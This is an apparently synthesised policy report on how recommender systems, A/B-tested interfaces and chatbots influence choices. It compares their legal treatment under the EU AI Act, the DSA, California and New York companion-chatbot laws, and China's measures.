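# Should Ranking and Recommender Systems Be Overseen Like Interactive AI Agents?

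## How ranking systems, interfaces and AI agents influence choices

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user, usually from predictions about that user's behaviour. Recommender systems fill social media feeds, choose the next video and arrange products in online shops, and search engines rank results by related methods. An interactive AI system, such as a chatbot, replies to what a person tells it. Both kinds of system can influence what someone reads, buys or believes. But some legal duties for AI, such as telling people that they are dealing with a machine, apply only when a person interacts with the system directly.

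Suppose a shop wants to sell a customer a particular pair of headphones. If its chatbot uses the customer's data to recommend them, such a duty may apply. If the shop instead uses the same data to predict the customer's response and puts the headphones at the top of a results page, the duty may not apply, though the customer may be just as likely to buy them. Whether it makes sense to treat the two systems differently depends first on how each one influences choices.

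Feeds and results pages are usually optimisers, meaning systems that choose among options to raise a measured score such as clicks, watch time or sales. That score is the system's objective. Many objectives are based on engagement, meaning measured user activity such as likes, shares and time spent. A non-conversational optimiser influences people by selecting, ordering or presenting options, without holding a conversation.

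### How a recommender builds a feed

A recommender system starts by gathering candidates. According to Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) in *Agentic AI*, the largest platforms held hundreds of millions of items by the 2010s. No ranking model can score all of them each time someone opens an app, so a method that needs less computation first narrows the pool. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version that represents the user and every item as a list of numbers and keeps the items whose similarity to the user passes a threshold. This step errs on the side of keeping too many items, because a later step can remove poor ones but cannot recover good ones it left out.

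X, formerly Twitter, published much of its recommendation code in 2023. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) traces the steps that code used to select posts. Each request gathered about 1,500 posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user followed. A simple model narrowed that pool, and a larger neural network evaluated the remaining posts. According to X's description of its 2026 code, the feed still draws posts from followed accounts and a worldwide pool, and ranks both with a model based on Grok, the company's language model.

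The system then estimates how likely the user is to like, share or reply to each candidate, and perhaps how many seconds they will spend on it. *Recommended Selves* (2026) compares this to an actuary's reasoning, because the system looks at how similar users responded to similar posts. A good deal of the prediction reflects the user rather than the post. *Baseline and Incremental* (2026), by Chen, Wang and colleagues, who worked on the feed at Meta, found a rank correlation of 0.69 on Instagram between the predicted chance of a like and the viewer's own past rate of liking things. A predicted reaction also doesn't show that the user wants more of the same. A Stanford-led study found that X's feed wrongly treats outrage as interest, according to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026).

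The system then combines the predictions into one score. The usual formula, which engineers call a value model, is a weighted sum:

score = (weight₁ × prediction₁) + (weight₂ × prediction₂) + …

Li and Gao usefully distinguish predicting a reaction, a forecast that can be right or wrong, from setting what each reaction is worth, which is a judgment by the platform.

Ranking systems mostly sort items by score, then make a final pass that considers how the items fit together. X's code, for instance, includes measures against a monotonous feed, as Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. The platform records what the user does with the result and uses those records to train the next round of predictions, so the system partly shapes its own training data. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an item's past engagement rate on Instagram depends partly on the ranker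 that decided who saw it. This loop also makes it possible for a system to gain by changing what its users want.

### What the weights decide

Suppose a feed has room for one more item, and there are two candidates. The operator assigns a weight of 1 to likes, 1 to shares, and 0.1 to each expected second of watching.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a share | Expected seconds | Score with watch time | Score without |
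|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 0.10 | 0.02 | 20 | 2.12 | 0.12 |
| Item B | 0.04 | 0.05 | 35 | 3.59 | 0.09 |

Item B scores well above A when the formula includes watch time and below A when it doesn't, although the items, the user and the predictions are the same in both columns. Any watch-time weight above 0.002 per second puts B ahead, because B's fifteen extra seconds then outweigh A's lead of 0.03 on the other two terms. Without watch time, B still overtakes A if a share counts for more than two likes. That ratio is modest by industry standards. Antipov reports that in the weights X published on 13 August 2026, copying a post's link counted for 40 times as much as a like.

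YouTube made such a change around 2011 and 2012, when it replaced clicks with watch time and session length as its main targets. Gamba and colleagues find two explanations for the change. One is that clicks had rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, so watch time looked like a better sign that people valued a video. The other is that watch time converts more directly into advertising. Both can be true, and the formula is the same under either explanation.

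On many platforms, software sets weights such as 0.1. Meta tunes Instagram's weights by online Bayesian optimisation, a search procedure that tries settings on live users and uses the results to choose what to try next. The search aims to improve a few top-level metrics chosen by people, chiefly the number of sessions and of daily active users. An overseer who asks why a share counts for so much may learn only that sessions went up. Meta doesn't always favour time spent, though. Chen and colleagues describe a term based on the chance that a viewer taps "See more" to request similar posts. Meta launched it because it raised a measure of interest in posts from unfollowed accounts by 0.63%, even though time spent on the feed fell by 0.118%.

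Simulations by Li and Gao suggest that the effects of a ranking formula can't be judged from its weights alone and have to be tested by running it. X cut the weight on replies from 13.5 to 5.0 between its 2023 and 2026 releases, but when Li and Gao ran the new weights through their reconstruction of the 2023 system, the order of posts hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.995 with the old order). Changing how the formula combines its terms had a larger effect. When they added a rule that holds back a post's score unless the system also predicts enough replies and quotes, the share of exposure going to low-credibility sources fell by about 8% at a demanding setting. The simulations used posts about the 2024 US election and a stand-in for X's own model, so the size of either effect on the real platform is uncertain.

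### How A/B testing turns an interface into an optimiser

Choice architecture is the way a service presents options. It includes their order, the defaults, the wording and the effort each option takes, and companies tune all of these. In an A/B test, a company shows different versions of a page to randomly chosen groups of users, compares the groups on some metric, keeps the version that did best, and then tests it against a new one. Once software assigns the users, compares the results and moves traffic to the better version, the interface meets the definition of an optimiser, even if no model predicts anything about the individual visitor.

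A news site might test two sign-up screens, one with a plain button for continuing without a subscription and one with the same option in small grey type. If sign-ups rise from 3.0% on the first screen to 3.6% on the second, readers may like the second better because it is less cluttered, or some may have missed the grey text and thought they had to pay. The test only counts sign-ups, so it can't show which explanation is right, and a company whose objective is sign-ups would choose the second screen either way. The company could detect some of the mistaken sign-ups with a longer-term metric, such as how many subscribers cancel within a month, but only if it thought to include one.

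Large services can detect very small effects by testing versions on a share of their traffic. The Instagram experiments that Chen and colleagues report gave each version 3% of traffic and measured sessions to within about 0.02%. Designers could not have guessed differences that small, so the choice between versions depends on the test results.

A dark pattern is an interface that deceives or pressures users into choices they would not otherwise make. Harry Brignull coined the term in 2010, according to *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019). A nudge is a related but more respectable technique, which *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) defines as an attempt to influence behaviour through people's cognition without limiting their freedom of choice. Researchers disagree about whether a dark pattern has to be intentional. *DECEPTICON* (2025) makes intent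 central to separate dark patterns from bad design, while *A Scenario Analysis* defines them by what the design makes people do.

A definition based on intent would not cover the grey sign-up link if the designer only wanted a tidier screen. A definition based on effect fits an automated test better, since the test selects a design by its score on a metric. But a company that learns why the grey link won and keeps it has made a decision, so its intent is no longer hard to establish.

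Deceptive variants can also end up in a test without anyone asking for them. *Deception at Scale* (2025) audited 15 types of shop interface component written by language models. More than half of the components contained at least one deceptive design even when the prompt didn't ask for one. Prompts that mentioned business interests, such as larger orders, raised the number, and prompts about users' interests did not lower it by as much. A shop that generated page variants this way and kept the one with the most sales could end up with a deceptive page that nobody had planned.

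### How a chatbot or an agent differs

With a chatbot, the person usually starts the exchange and sets its subject. A question about headphones, for example, limits what counts as a reasonable reply. With a feed, the user opens the app and the system picks everything after that. Search falls somewhere between, since the user supplies the query but the system orders the results. An AI agent carries out tasks for a person by taking actions such as booking or buying. It starts with an instruction and then deals with other services on its own, where it may well encounter ranked lists or dark patterns (deceptive interface designs). A recommender that the buyer never saw can therefore influence a purchase made through an agent. The benchmark *SusBench* (2025) tests whether agents that operate a computer fall for the dark patterns that deceive people.

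A chatbot's user can also ask why it suggested something. The answer may be wrong or self-serving, but the user can press the point, ask for alternatives or check a claim elsewhere. A feed makes no claim to check and offers at most a "not interested" button. Machidon (2025), in *Beyond Algorethics*, notes that users often don't know how their data shapes what they see, which limits their ability to contest it. But being able to question a system helps only users who suspect there is something to question. Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026), in *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, argue that deception is moving from visible interface tricks into default settings, automated suggestions and conversation itself, where people find it harder to spot and easier to tolerate.

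Conversations, agents and feeds differ most in the records they leave. A conversation leaves a transcript, which the user can often save and show to a journalist, a court or a regulator. An agent leaves records of bookings and payments, but not necessarily of the options it passed over. A feed leaves the user almost no record, because the order of posts changes within hours and the posts that weren't selected never appear. The operator can keep much more, and Meta's engineers work from logs of individual candidates and the predictions for each. Gamba and colleagues write that outsiders have no access to the retrieval logic or ranking models of the large platforms. Even a perfect copy of one person's feed would show little, because an effect on sessions of a few hundredths of a percent can be detected only by comparing large groups of users.

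Gamba and colleagues nonetheless treat recommenders as forerunners of today's agents. Both need infrastructure to run on, data to reason from and an objective, and someone other than the user may control all three.

### What oversight could mean

Calls to oversee a system can refer to quite different powers, and some carry over from chatbots to feeds more easily than others.

Disclosure is the lightest form of oversight. A chatbot can tell users in one sentence that they are talking to a machine, but it is less clear what a ranking system should disclose. X's 2023 release was the first time a major platform had published its engagement formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, yet the code did not show how much a higher score extends a post's reach. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* raises a similar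 doubt about the partial release of X's code, which left Grok's role in the ranking unclear.

On Instagram, a new ranking term is a configuration change that goes live within hours and can be removed just as quickly. Meta tests such terms on real users because replaying old logs cannot show how people will respond. Since these tests already release the change to some users, a rule on testing before release would have to govern the experiment itself, for example by specifying which harms it must measure and what result should stop it.

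Monitoring means watching a system after launch, and ranking systems change enough to need it. Instagram added one term to its ranking on the basis of a 0.066% gain in sessions, but after eight weeks of retuning around that term, Chen and colleagues could no longer detect the gain. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's own reading of X's public code, lists five successive values for the penalty on a predicted "not interested" response between August and December 2026, from −43.2 to −55.72. Incident reports, which tell an authority when something has gone wrong, suit ranking systems less well. Unlike a harmful chat, which has a date and a text, harm from a feed may build up over months without any one event to report.

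User controls let people change the system themselves. AT Protocol's *MySky* describes a feed on the social network Bluesky, introduced in September 2026, whose settings panel shows the entire ranking pipeline as it runs. Most feeds offer far less, and a button that hides one post doesn't change the ranking weights.

An outside audit checks whether a system matches its operator's description. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, who owns X, promised in July 2026 to publish the whole codebase and invite third parties to verify that the running system matches it. Such an audit would show whether X runs the code it publishes, but measuring how that code affects people would also require experimental data.

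Finally, an authority may have the power to order changes. In the example above, disclosure would reveal the weight of 0.1 on watch time, and an order could require the operator to lower it below 0.002, which would rank item A first. But Meta tunes its weights jointly, so changing one changes the best values for all the others. An operator under such an order could retune the remaining weights toward the same metric and probably recover part of its loss on that metric. An order about the metric itself would be harder to get around, but also much more intrusive.

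## Duties that apply only when a person interacts with an AI system

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU's 2024 AI Act has required the provider of an AI system to design it so that people learn they are interacting with AI no later than their first interaction with it. The provider is usually the company that develops the system and markets it under its own name.

The duty covers only systems that interact directly with people. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) give the most detailed account of what counts as direct interaction. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. But the authorities that enforce the duty will probably start from the guidelines, so their wording affects whether a feed has to carry a notice.

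### What counts as interacting directly

A system must meet all four conditions in paragraph 30 of the guidelines. It must be an AI system, which rules out simple automatic replies such as a traditional out-of-office email. The provider must also intend it to interact. The European Commission takes this to mean that the system can take part in a two-way "exchange of information or actions" with a "genuine conversational or responsive character". People must be able to give it input, which can be text, speech or a physical action, and it must be able to respond with output that fits the context. One prompt and one reply are enough, and the system may start the exchange. Systems that only collect data passively, such as facial-recognition gates, don't qualify. Spam filters don't either, because they collect one-off feedback at most.

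The third condition is that the interaction is direct, which typically means in real time or close to it. A customer who talks to a human agent isn't interacting directly with the AI tool that drafts the agent's replies. But a company isn't exempt from the duty just because its staff could step in and review what a chatbot writes. Finally, the system must interact with natural persons, so calls between two machines don't count if no person is meant to see the result.

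According to the guidelines' examples, the duty covers chatbots, voice assistants, AI companions, robotic pets, social media bots and AI agents that can interact with people. It does not cover recommender systems, search that retrieves content without generating or changing any, text auto-completion, machine translation, virtual try-on tools or route planners that answer a single request.

An agent that books a table or negotiates a contract has an extra duty to disclose both that it is artificial and whom it acts for. At key steps, including when it relies on output from other AI systems, it should also identify itself to the person who instructed it. An agent that picks headphones from a shop's ranked list would therefore have to identify itself to the buyer, but this duty would not require it to explain how the shop ranked the headphones.

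### Whether a feed holds a two-way exchange

The European Commission lists recommender systems as outside the duty, and paragraph 51 adds that they do not "in principle" interact directly with users. Yet a short-video feed seems to meet the four conditions on their wording alone. When a viewer swipes a video away after two seconds, the system records the swipe, updates its predictions and shows another video. The swipe is a physical action, the next video depends on it, and no human employee is involved in between. Neither passage explains the exclusion, so the reason has to come from the rest of the text.

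A feed may still count as interacting with its users when it collects data passively, because the guidelines exclude passive collection only where the system can't take part in an exchange, and a feed responds almost at once. Much of its data, such as how long someone pauses on a video, comes from people who aren't trying to communicate with it, but some input is deliberate, such as a tap on Instagram's "See more".

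Another possible reason is that a feed selects existing content whereas a chatbot writes something new, but this fits the entry on search and not some others. A virtual try-on tool is outside the duty even though it generates an image of a product on the customer, and a robotic pet that may produce only movement and noise is inside it.

The required content of the notice provides a better explanation. Providers must tell people about the "artificial, non-human nature of the interacting counterpart", which implies that the system has a role that a person, or an animal in the pet's case, could fill. Chatbots, companions, phone hotlines and booking agents have such a role, but spam filters, route planners and feeds don't. For example, hardly anyone who swipes past a video thinks a person has noticed and is choosing the next one.

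This reading accounts for most of the entries on both lists, and it holds for an ordinary feed. But it makes Article 50(1) a rule against mistaking a machine for a living counterpart. Whether information flows both ways then matters less than the guidelines' definition suggests, and how strongly a system influences people doesn't matter at all. (The Act's separate ban on certain manipulative techniques doesn't depend on a conversation.)

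The distinction is less clear for services that mix the two. Suppose a video app adds a box where users can type "less football, more cooking". If the app writes back, it contains a chatbot, but if it only reorders the feed, it is closer to the route planner, which also takes a request and returns a result. A search engine that writes an answer above its links no longer fits the exemption for search that generates nothing. The guidelines require notices for the specific AI-generated outputs in a mixed service, so the written answer would probably need one, but the ranked links below it probably would not, even if a reader clicks the first link only because it comes first.

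If a court found that a feed interacts directly with people, its operator might argue that the interaction is obvious, which is one of the Act's two exceptions. That argument would be hard to win, because the Commission limits the exception to cases with almost no doubt. It also rules out the exception for systems that children or other vulnerable people can use, since the interaction is less obvious to them.

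### What an AI notice would do for a feed

The stated aims of the notice are to help people make informed decisions about a system's output, avoid relying on it too much, and trust it about as much as it deserves. The European Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* also mentions avoiding misinformation and deception.

These aims make sense for a results page too. A shop may list a pair of headphones first because it expects them to make the most profit, and a shopper may assume they are the best pair. The shopper would be trusting the ranking too much and might make a worse decision. Overreliance is probably a bigger concern in search, where people want an answer, than in a feed they open for entertainment.

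But the shopper is wrong about why an item comes first, and a notice that corrects a mistake a chatbot's user might have about who is talking would not fix that. Telling the shopper that the page uses AI would not help either. The European Commission already considers a general statement that a website's services use AI too vague even for interactive systems. A useful notice on a ranking would have to give the main factors behind the order, which the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 regulation on online services, separately requires online platforms to disclose.

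The notice also gives the chatbot's user little protection. The shop's chatbot has to disclose that it is an AI system, but Article 50(1) doesn't require it to say that it favours high-margin products. Extending the article unchanged to feeds would tell people little they don't already know.

The guidance on periodic reminders fits feeds better. The Commission expects a single notice to be enough in most cases, but it calls for periodic reminders in riskier settings, such as where users may form emotional attachments or be at risk of "addiction-like behaviours". Attachment is mainly a concern with AI companions, but compulsive use is also a concern with endless scrolling. Even so, a reminder of the time spent would probably do more for someone who can't stop scrolling than a reminder that software chose the videos.

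A feed may also contain AI-generated videos. Under Article 50(4), anyone who uses an AI system professionally to make a deep fake must disclose that it is artificial. A platform that only distributes the deep fake does not have this duty, even if its recommender system shows it to millions of people. The Commission merely encourages the platform to preserve the label.

### Companion chatbots in California and New York

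California and New York have laws that go well beyond disclosure but cover only companion chatbots, a narrower group of systems that can maintain something like a personal relationship with a user.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) sets legal duties for companion chatbots. It defines these as AI systems with a natural language interface that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Bots used only for customer service are exempt. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) points out that the definition depends on what a system can do, so it probably covers some general-purpose chatbots that nobody markets as companions.

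The law has been in force since 1 January 2026. Operators must tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, and must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

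On 10 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second law, Adam's Law, which replaces the duties for known minors with a much longer list. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and most of the new duties start on 1 July 2027. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires operators either to determine each user's age or to apply the main protections for children to everyone. Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot that children may use, an operator must assess the risks to them and take steps to reduce those risks. Independent auditors then check compliance. By default, a child can use the chatbot for no more than one hour per session and two hours per day, push notifications are off, and the chatbot keeps no memory of past conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from flattering a child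 excessively or discouraging the child from taking breaks.

Most of these duties would make sense without a conversation. A feed could have a two-hour limit or silent notifications just as easily, and its operator could assess a new version for risks to children. The rule on memory would change a feed more. A feed's equivalent of past conversations is the user's viewing and liking history. Switching that off would remove a good part of the personalisation, whereas a chatbot without memory can still answer the user's current question.

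*California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that on the same day, Governor Newsom signed a separate law requiring social media companies either to keep under-16s off their platforms or to stop offering them tools such as infinite scroll and autoplay. The state therefore treats both chatbots and feeds as a risk to children, but it requires time limits, assessments and audits for chatbots, while it restricts particular features of feeds.

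In New York's first companion law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* defines an AI companion as a system that simulates a sustained human relationship by doing all three of the following: remembering past interactions and preferences to personalise the exchange and keep the user engaged, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and sustaining a dialogue about personal matters. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* finds California's definition slightly broader because it doesn't mention memory or unprompted questions. A recommender system comes close to meeting New York's first criterion, since it stores what people did and uses it to keep them engaged. It also counts as AI under the same section, which covers systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions". But it falls outside the law because it doesn't ask about emotions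 or hold a dialogue.

New York's AI companion safeguard law took effect on 5 November 2025. It mainly requires safeguards, plus clear notices and reminders that the user is not talking to a human (Manatt, *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*). The safeguards include detecting and responding to suicidal ideation (Fenwick, *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*).

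A second New York law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, covers far more chatbots and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) applies to any generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives ongoing, adaptive responses, except some single-purpose tools. It bars twelve "unsafe" features for users under 18. These include flattery, claims to have human emotions, and the use of personal details the user gave more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. They also include output that optimises engagement in a way that overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data.

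The clause on engagement comes closest to regulating an objective. It still lets a chatbot optimise for engagement as long as its guardrails come first, and it protects users only as well as the company's guardrails do. The same concern would apply to a feed ranked for engagement, but a feed has no natural language interface. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that New York regulates addictive feeds for minors through a separate act.

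None of these state laws would normally apply to the shop's chatbot that recommends headphones, because they all exempt chatbots limited to customer service. New York's new law exempts them only if they can't respond on other topics. Of the rules discussed so far, only the EU's covers the shop's chatbot, and it requires little more than a notice.

### China's measures on human-like AI

China's interim measures, in force since 15 July 2026, apply to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to offer the public ongoing emotional interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the measures do not cover customer service, question answering, work assistants, education or research if they involve no such interaction.

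Several duties resemble the American ones. Article 18 in City-Yuwa's full translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), requires providers to tell users they are dealing with AI, remind them again if they show signs of dependence, and prompt them about their usage time after every two hours of continuous use. Article 19 requires an easy exit and forbids a service from prolonging the conversation when a user asks to leave. Providers must file a safety assessment at launch and when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

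Article 8 bans psychological manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions and harms their interests. Article 10 bars providers from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction.

A ban on goals is more demanding than a notice because it restricts what the company may try to achieve. It may be hard to enforce against a company that tunes its AI companion to increase daily sessions. The company can reply that sessions were its goal and dependence was a side effect, and its internal metrics would support that claim. Article 8 helps with this because it also bans excessively catering to users in ways that induce dependence and damage their real relationships. The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when someone's life or health has suffered, but authorities can also order a provider to stop the service.

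China had already regulated feeds, which these measures do not cover. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) describes rules from 2022 that cover feeds, search rankings and shopping recommendations and require an option to turn off personalisation. Article 26 of the newer measures requires companion services to register their algorithms under the 2022 system. China therefore extended this registration duty from recommender systems to companions, the reverse of proposals to extend chatbot rules to feeds.

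### Harmful manipulation in the general-purpose AI code

The EU also has a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which model providers can follow to show they meet their duties under the AI Act. The code names harmful manipulation as a risk that providers of the most capable models should assess. Unlike Article 50(1), this duty applies even when nobody interacts with the model directly, so it might seem better suited to feeds.

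The code leaves out most ranking and recommender systems for a different reason, which is that its duties depend on how general the model is. The European Commission notes that the AI Act describes a general-purpose AI system as one that is based on a general-purpose model and can serve a variety of purposes. A model that predicts likes, replies and seconds of watching serves one purpose. It is normally not a general-purpose model, however many people it influences, so its operator has no duty under the code to assess whether it manipulates them.

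This could become less clear with models like X's Grok-based ranking model. If a platform used a general-purpose model to rank posts, that model's provider might have to consider manipulation. But the assessment would cover the model, and the code would not by itself require the platform to study how its feed affects users. If the platform instead trained a separate model that could only predict reactions, that model would not be general-purpose just because it used the language model's architecture.

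### Which duties an ordinary feed bears

In this table, an "ordinary feed" means one that selects and orders other people's posts and has no chat function. The answers cover only the rules on interactive and general-purpose AI, except where the table names another law.

| Duty | Where it applies, and status | Does a feed bear it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with AI | AI Act, California, New York and China, all in force | No |
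| Disclose whom an agent acts for | AI Act guidelines, non-binding | No, but an agent that uses the feed may |
| Respond to signs of suicide risk | California, New York and China, in force | No |
| Remind users of time spent or to take a break | California (known minors) and China, in force | No |
| Limit a child's daily use and switch off notifications by default | California, from 1 July 2027 | No |
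| Assess risks to children before release and submit to audits | California, from 1 July 2027 | No |
| Keep engagement optimisation from overriding safety guardrails for minors | New York, from 1 January 2027 | No |
| Avoid making addiction or psychological control a goal | China, in force | No |
| Register the algorithm with the authorities | China, in force | Yes, under the 2022 rules, if it can sway public opinion or mobilise people |
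| Assess the risk of harmful manipulation | EU code of practice, for the most capable general-purpose models | Normally no |

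## Laws that reach ranking systems without requiring a conversation

The operator of an ordinary feed owes its users few duties under the rules on interactive AI, but it may owe them many under other laws. Those laws have different triggers, meaning the facts about a system that create a legal duty.

| Trigger | Main laws | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The ranking is biased or its criteria are hidden | US airline reservation rules; EU rules on ranking | US rules expired in 2004; EU consumer rules in force since May 2022 |
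| Manipulation is likely to cause significant harm | AI Act, Article 5 | In force since February 2025 |
| The service is an online platform, with extra duties for the largest | DSA | Fully in force since February 2024 |
| The system recommends content by algorithm | China's 2022 provisions; California's SB 976; New York's SAFE for Kids Act | China's in force; California's largely survived an appeal in September 2025; New York's starts 180 days after final rules |
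| The interface has certain design features | Digital Fairness Act; KIDS Act | EU proposals of November and September 2026 |

### Biased rankings and hidden criteria

In the early 1980s, US travel agents booked most flights through computer systems that airlines owned, chiefly American's Sabre and United's Apollo. Each owner could list its own flights first. Agents sold most tickets from the first screen, so a rival with a cheaper flight could lose the sale without the passenger hearing of it. In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated US airlines, barred airline-owned systems from using an airline's identity to rank flights. The owners also had to apply the same ranking criteria to every airline and disclose them on request.

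The ban was fairly easy to check, because it concerned a single input and agents who ran the same search saw the same order. It was also easy to get around, because an owner with a large network could favour connections that stay on one airline, which ranks large networks higher without naming any airline. The rules applied only while airlines owned the systems, and the Department of Transportation let the rules lapse in 2004, after US airlines had sold their stakes.

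The EU's 2022 Digital Markets Act similarly bans a few very large companies from ranking their own products above competitors' similar ones. Compliance is harder to check on a page that differs for every visitor. A shop's own brand may come first for one customer and fifth for the next, and both positions may be based on unbiased predictions of what each customer wants.

Most EU rules on ranking require disclosure instead. A 2019 regulation requires marketplaces and search engines to describe the main parameters behind their rankings and their relative importance. It mainly serves the businesses listed on these services, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing it. Shoppers have a similar right under the 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's general law on how businesses treat consumers. The directive also bans search results that hide that a seller paid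 for a higher place.

The shopper's right to know the main parameters covers only searches across several sellers, so a marketplace has to explain how it ranks headphones, but a shop that sells only its own stock does not. The marketplace can still keep the parameters' numerical weights secret. In the earlier example of a feed with two candidate items, the operator would have to disclose that watch time counts, but not its weight, which decides which item comes first.

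### Manipulation that causes significant harm

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans an AI system that meets three conditions. The system must use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The techniques must have the aim or effect of material distortion, a consumer-law term for substantially impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they otherwise would not have made. That decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Article 5(1)(b) has the same harm threshold and doesn't require a manipulative technique, but it covers only systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

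Neither ban requires the system to hold a conversation. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices give the example of a game that analyzes how a child plays and times unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. The guidelines also cover systems that learn manipulative techniques during training, even if no one at the company intended it. This matters for feeds because their operators usually choose a metric and leave the software to learn what raises it.

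The harm threshold excludes most everyday rankings, though. The shop might put a €180 pair of headphones above an equally good €120 pair because it predicts that this customer won't compare prices. Even if a court found that manipulative, a €60 loss would hardly count as significant harm. The guidelines allow authorities to consider how many people a practice affects, so doing the same to two million customers might come closer to the threshold. A feed that keeps showing weight-loss videos to a teenager with an eating disorder is a more plausible case, because the harm is serious and the act covers harm that builds up over time. An authority would still have to show that the ranking changed what the teenager did, and the best evidence is in the operator's own experiments.

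The guidelines also treat personalised recommendations as lawful persuasion when the algorithm is transparent and users have control over it. This gives operators a reason to explain their feeds and offer settings, but it could let a platform defend a harmful feed by pointing to a settings page that few people open.

Some automated tests may fall outside Article 5, however much harm they do. The act defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its output. Software that randomly shows each visitor one of two sign-up screens, counts the sign-ups and keeps the screen that gets more may not meet that definition.

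The AI Act also lists high-risk uses, for which providers have to manage risks, keep documentation and arrange human oversight. One entry covers AI systems intended to influence an election or how people vote. This would include a tool that chooses which campaign message each voter sees, but not a feed ranked for watch time, even if the feed changed more votes, because influencing votes is not its intended purpose. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to list the recommender systems of the largest social media platforms as high-risk regardless of purpose, but the final act left that entry out.

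### Platforms and systemic risk

The main EU law on large recommender systems is therefore the DSA. It applies to online platforms, which publish material that their users or sellers supply. Social networks, video-sharing sites and marketplaces are platforms, but a shop that sells only its own stock and a film service that licenses its whole catalogue are not.

Article 27 requires all but the smallest platforms to state in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommender systems, why some matter more than others, and how users can change them. Article 38 also requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including search engines, to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. The version without profiling need not be the default,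 and it can have the same objective as the personalised one. For instance, a platform could show everyone in France the videos that hold French viewers longest, and compulsive viewers might find that feed just as hard to leave.

Articles 34 and 35 are more demanding. At least once a year, the largest services must assess the systemic risks that their design creates, including risks to elections, fundamental rights, children, and physical and mental well-being. The assessment must specifically consider the recommender system. The service must then take reasonable measures to reduce the risks, which can include changing how it ranks content. These duties resemble the assessments that California will require of chatbot operators, but they apply whether or not a service converses with its users. In February 2026, the Commission relied on the DSA to issue a preliminary finding against TikTok's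 addictive design (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

Between yearly assessments, a service must do a new one only before introducing a function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. A new ranking term that adds 0.066% to sessions, like the one on Instagram, would probably not qualify. Neither would any single adjustment by software that continually retunes the weights. A feed could therefore change a great deal in a year without any single change requiring a new assessment.

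Article 25 looks like the DSA's most direct ban on manipulation, but an exemption removes most of the obvious cases. The article bars platforms from designing or running an interface in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. Article 25(2) exempts practices that the 2005 directive or the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already covers, and most dark patterns are meant to make a sale or obtain consent to data use. Article 25 would still cover a platform that hid the button for reporting illegal posts. EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* mentions Article 25 when it reports that Apple, Google, TikTok and other companies have argued that existing law already deals with manipulative design, but the article is a weak example of such law because of the exemption.

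The Commission's guidelines under the DSA address how platforms rank content for children. According to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, they recommend that platforms prioritise what children explicitly say they want over signals from their behaviour. If a child couldn't stop watching a video, a feed that followed this advice would give that behaviour less weight. The guidelines also recommend switching off autoplay, streaks and push notifications by default.

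### The use of a recommendation algorithm

China's 2022 provisions on algorithmic recommendation apply to online services that use algorithms to personalise, rank, filter or generate content, however few users they have and without proof of harm. A service must let users turn off personalisation and delete the tags it uses to target them, and it must explain the basic principles and purpose of its algorithm. Article 8 bans algorithmic models that induce addiction or excessive spending. Unlike the EU's disclosure rules, these provisions would cover the shop's ranking of its own headphones.

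Article 8 is probably easier to enforce than the later ban on making addiction a goal of AI companions, because it covers what a model induces as well as what the company intended. But its fines are capped at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), which alone would not deter a large platform.

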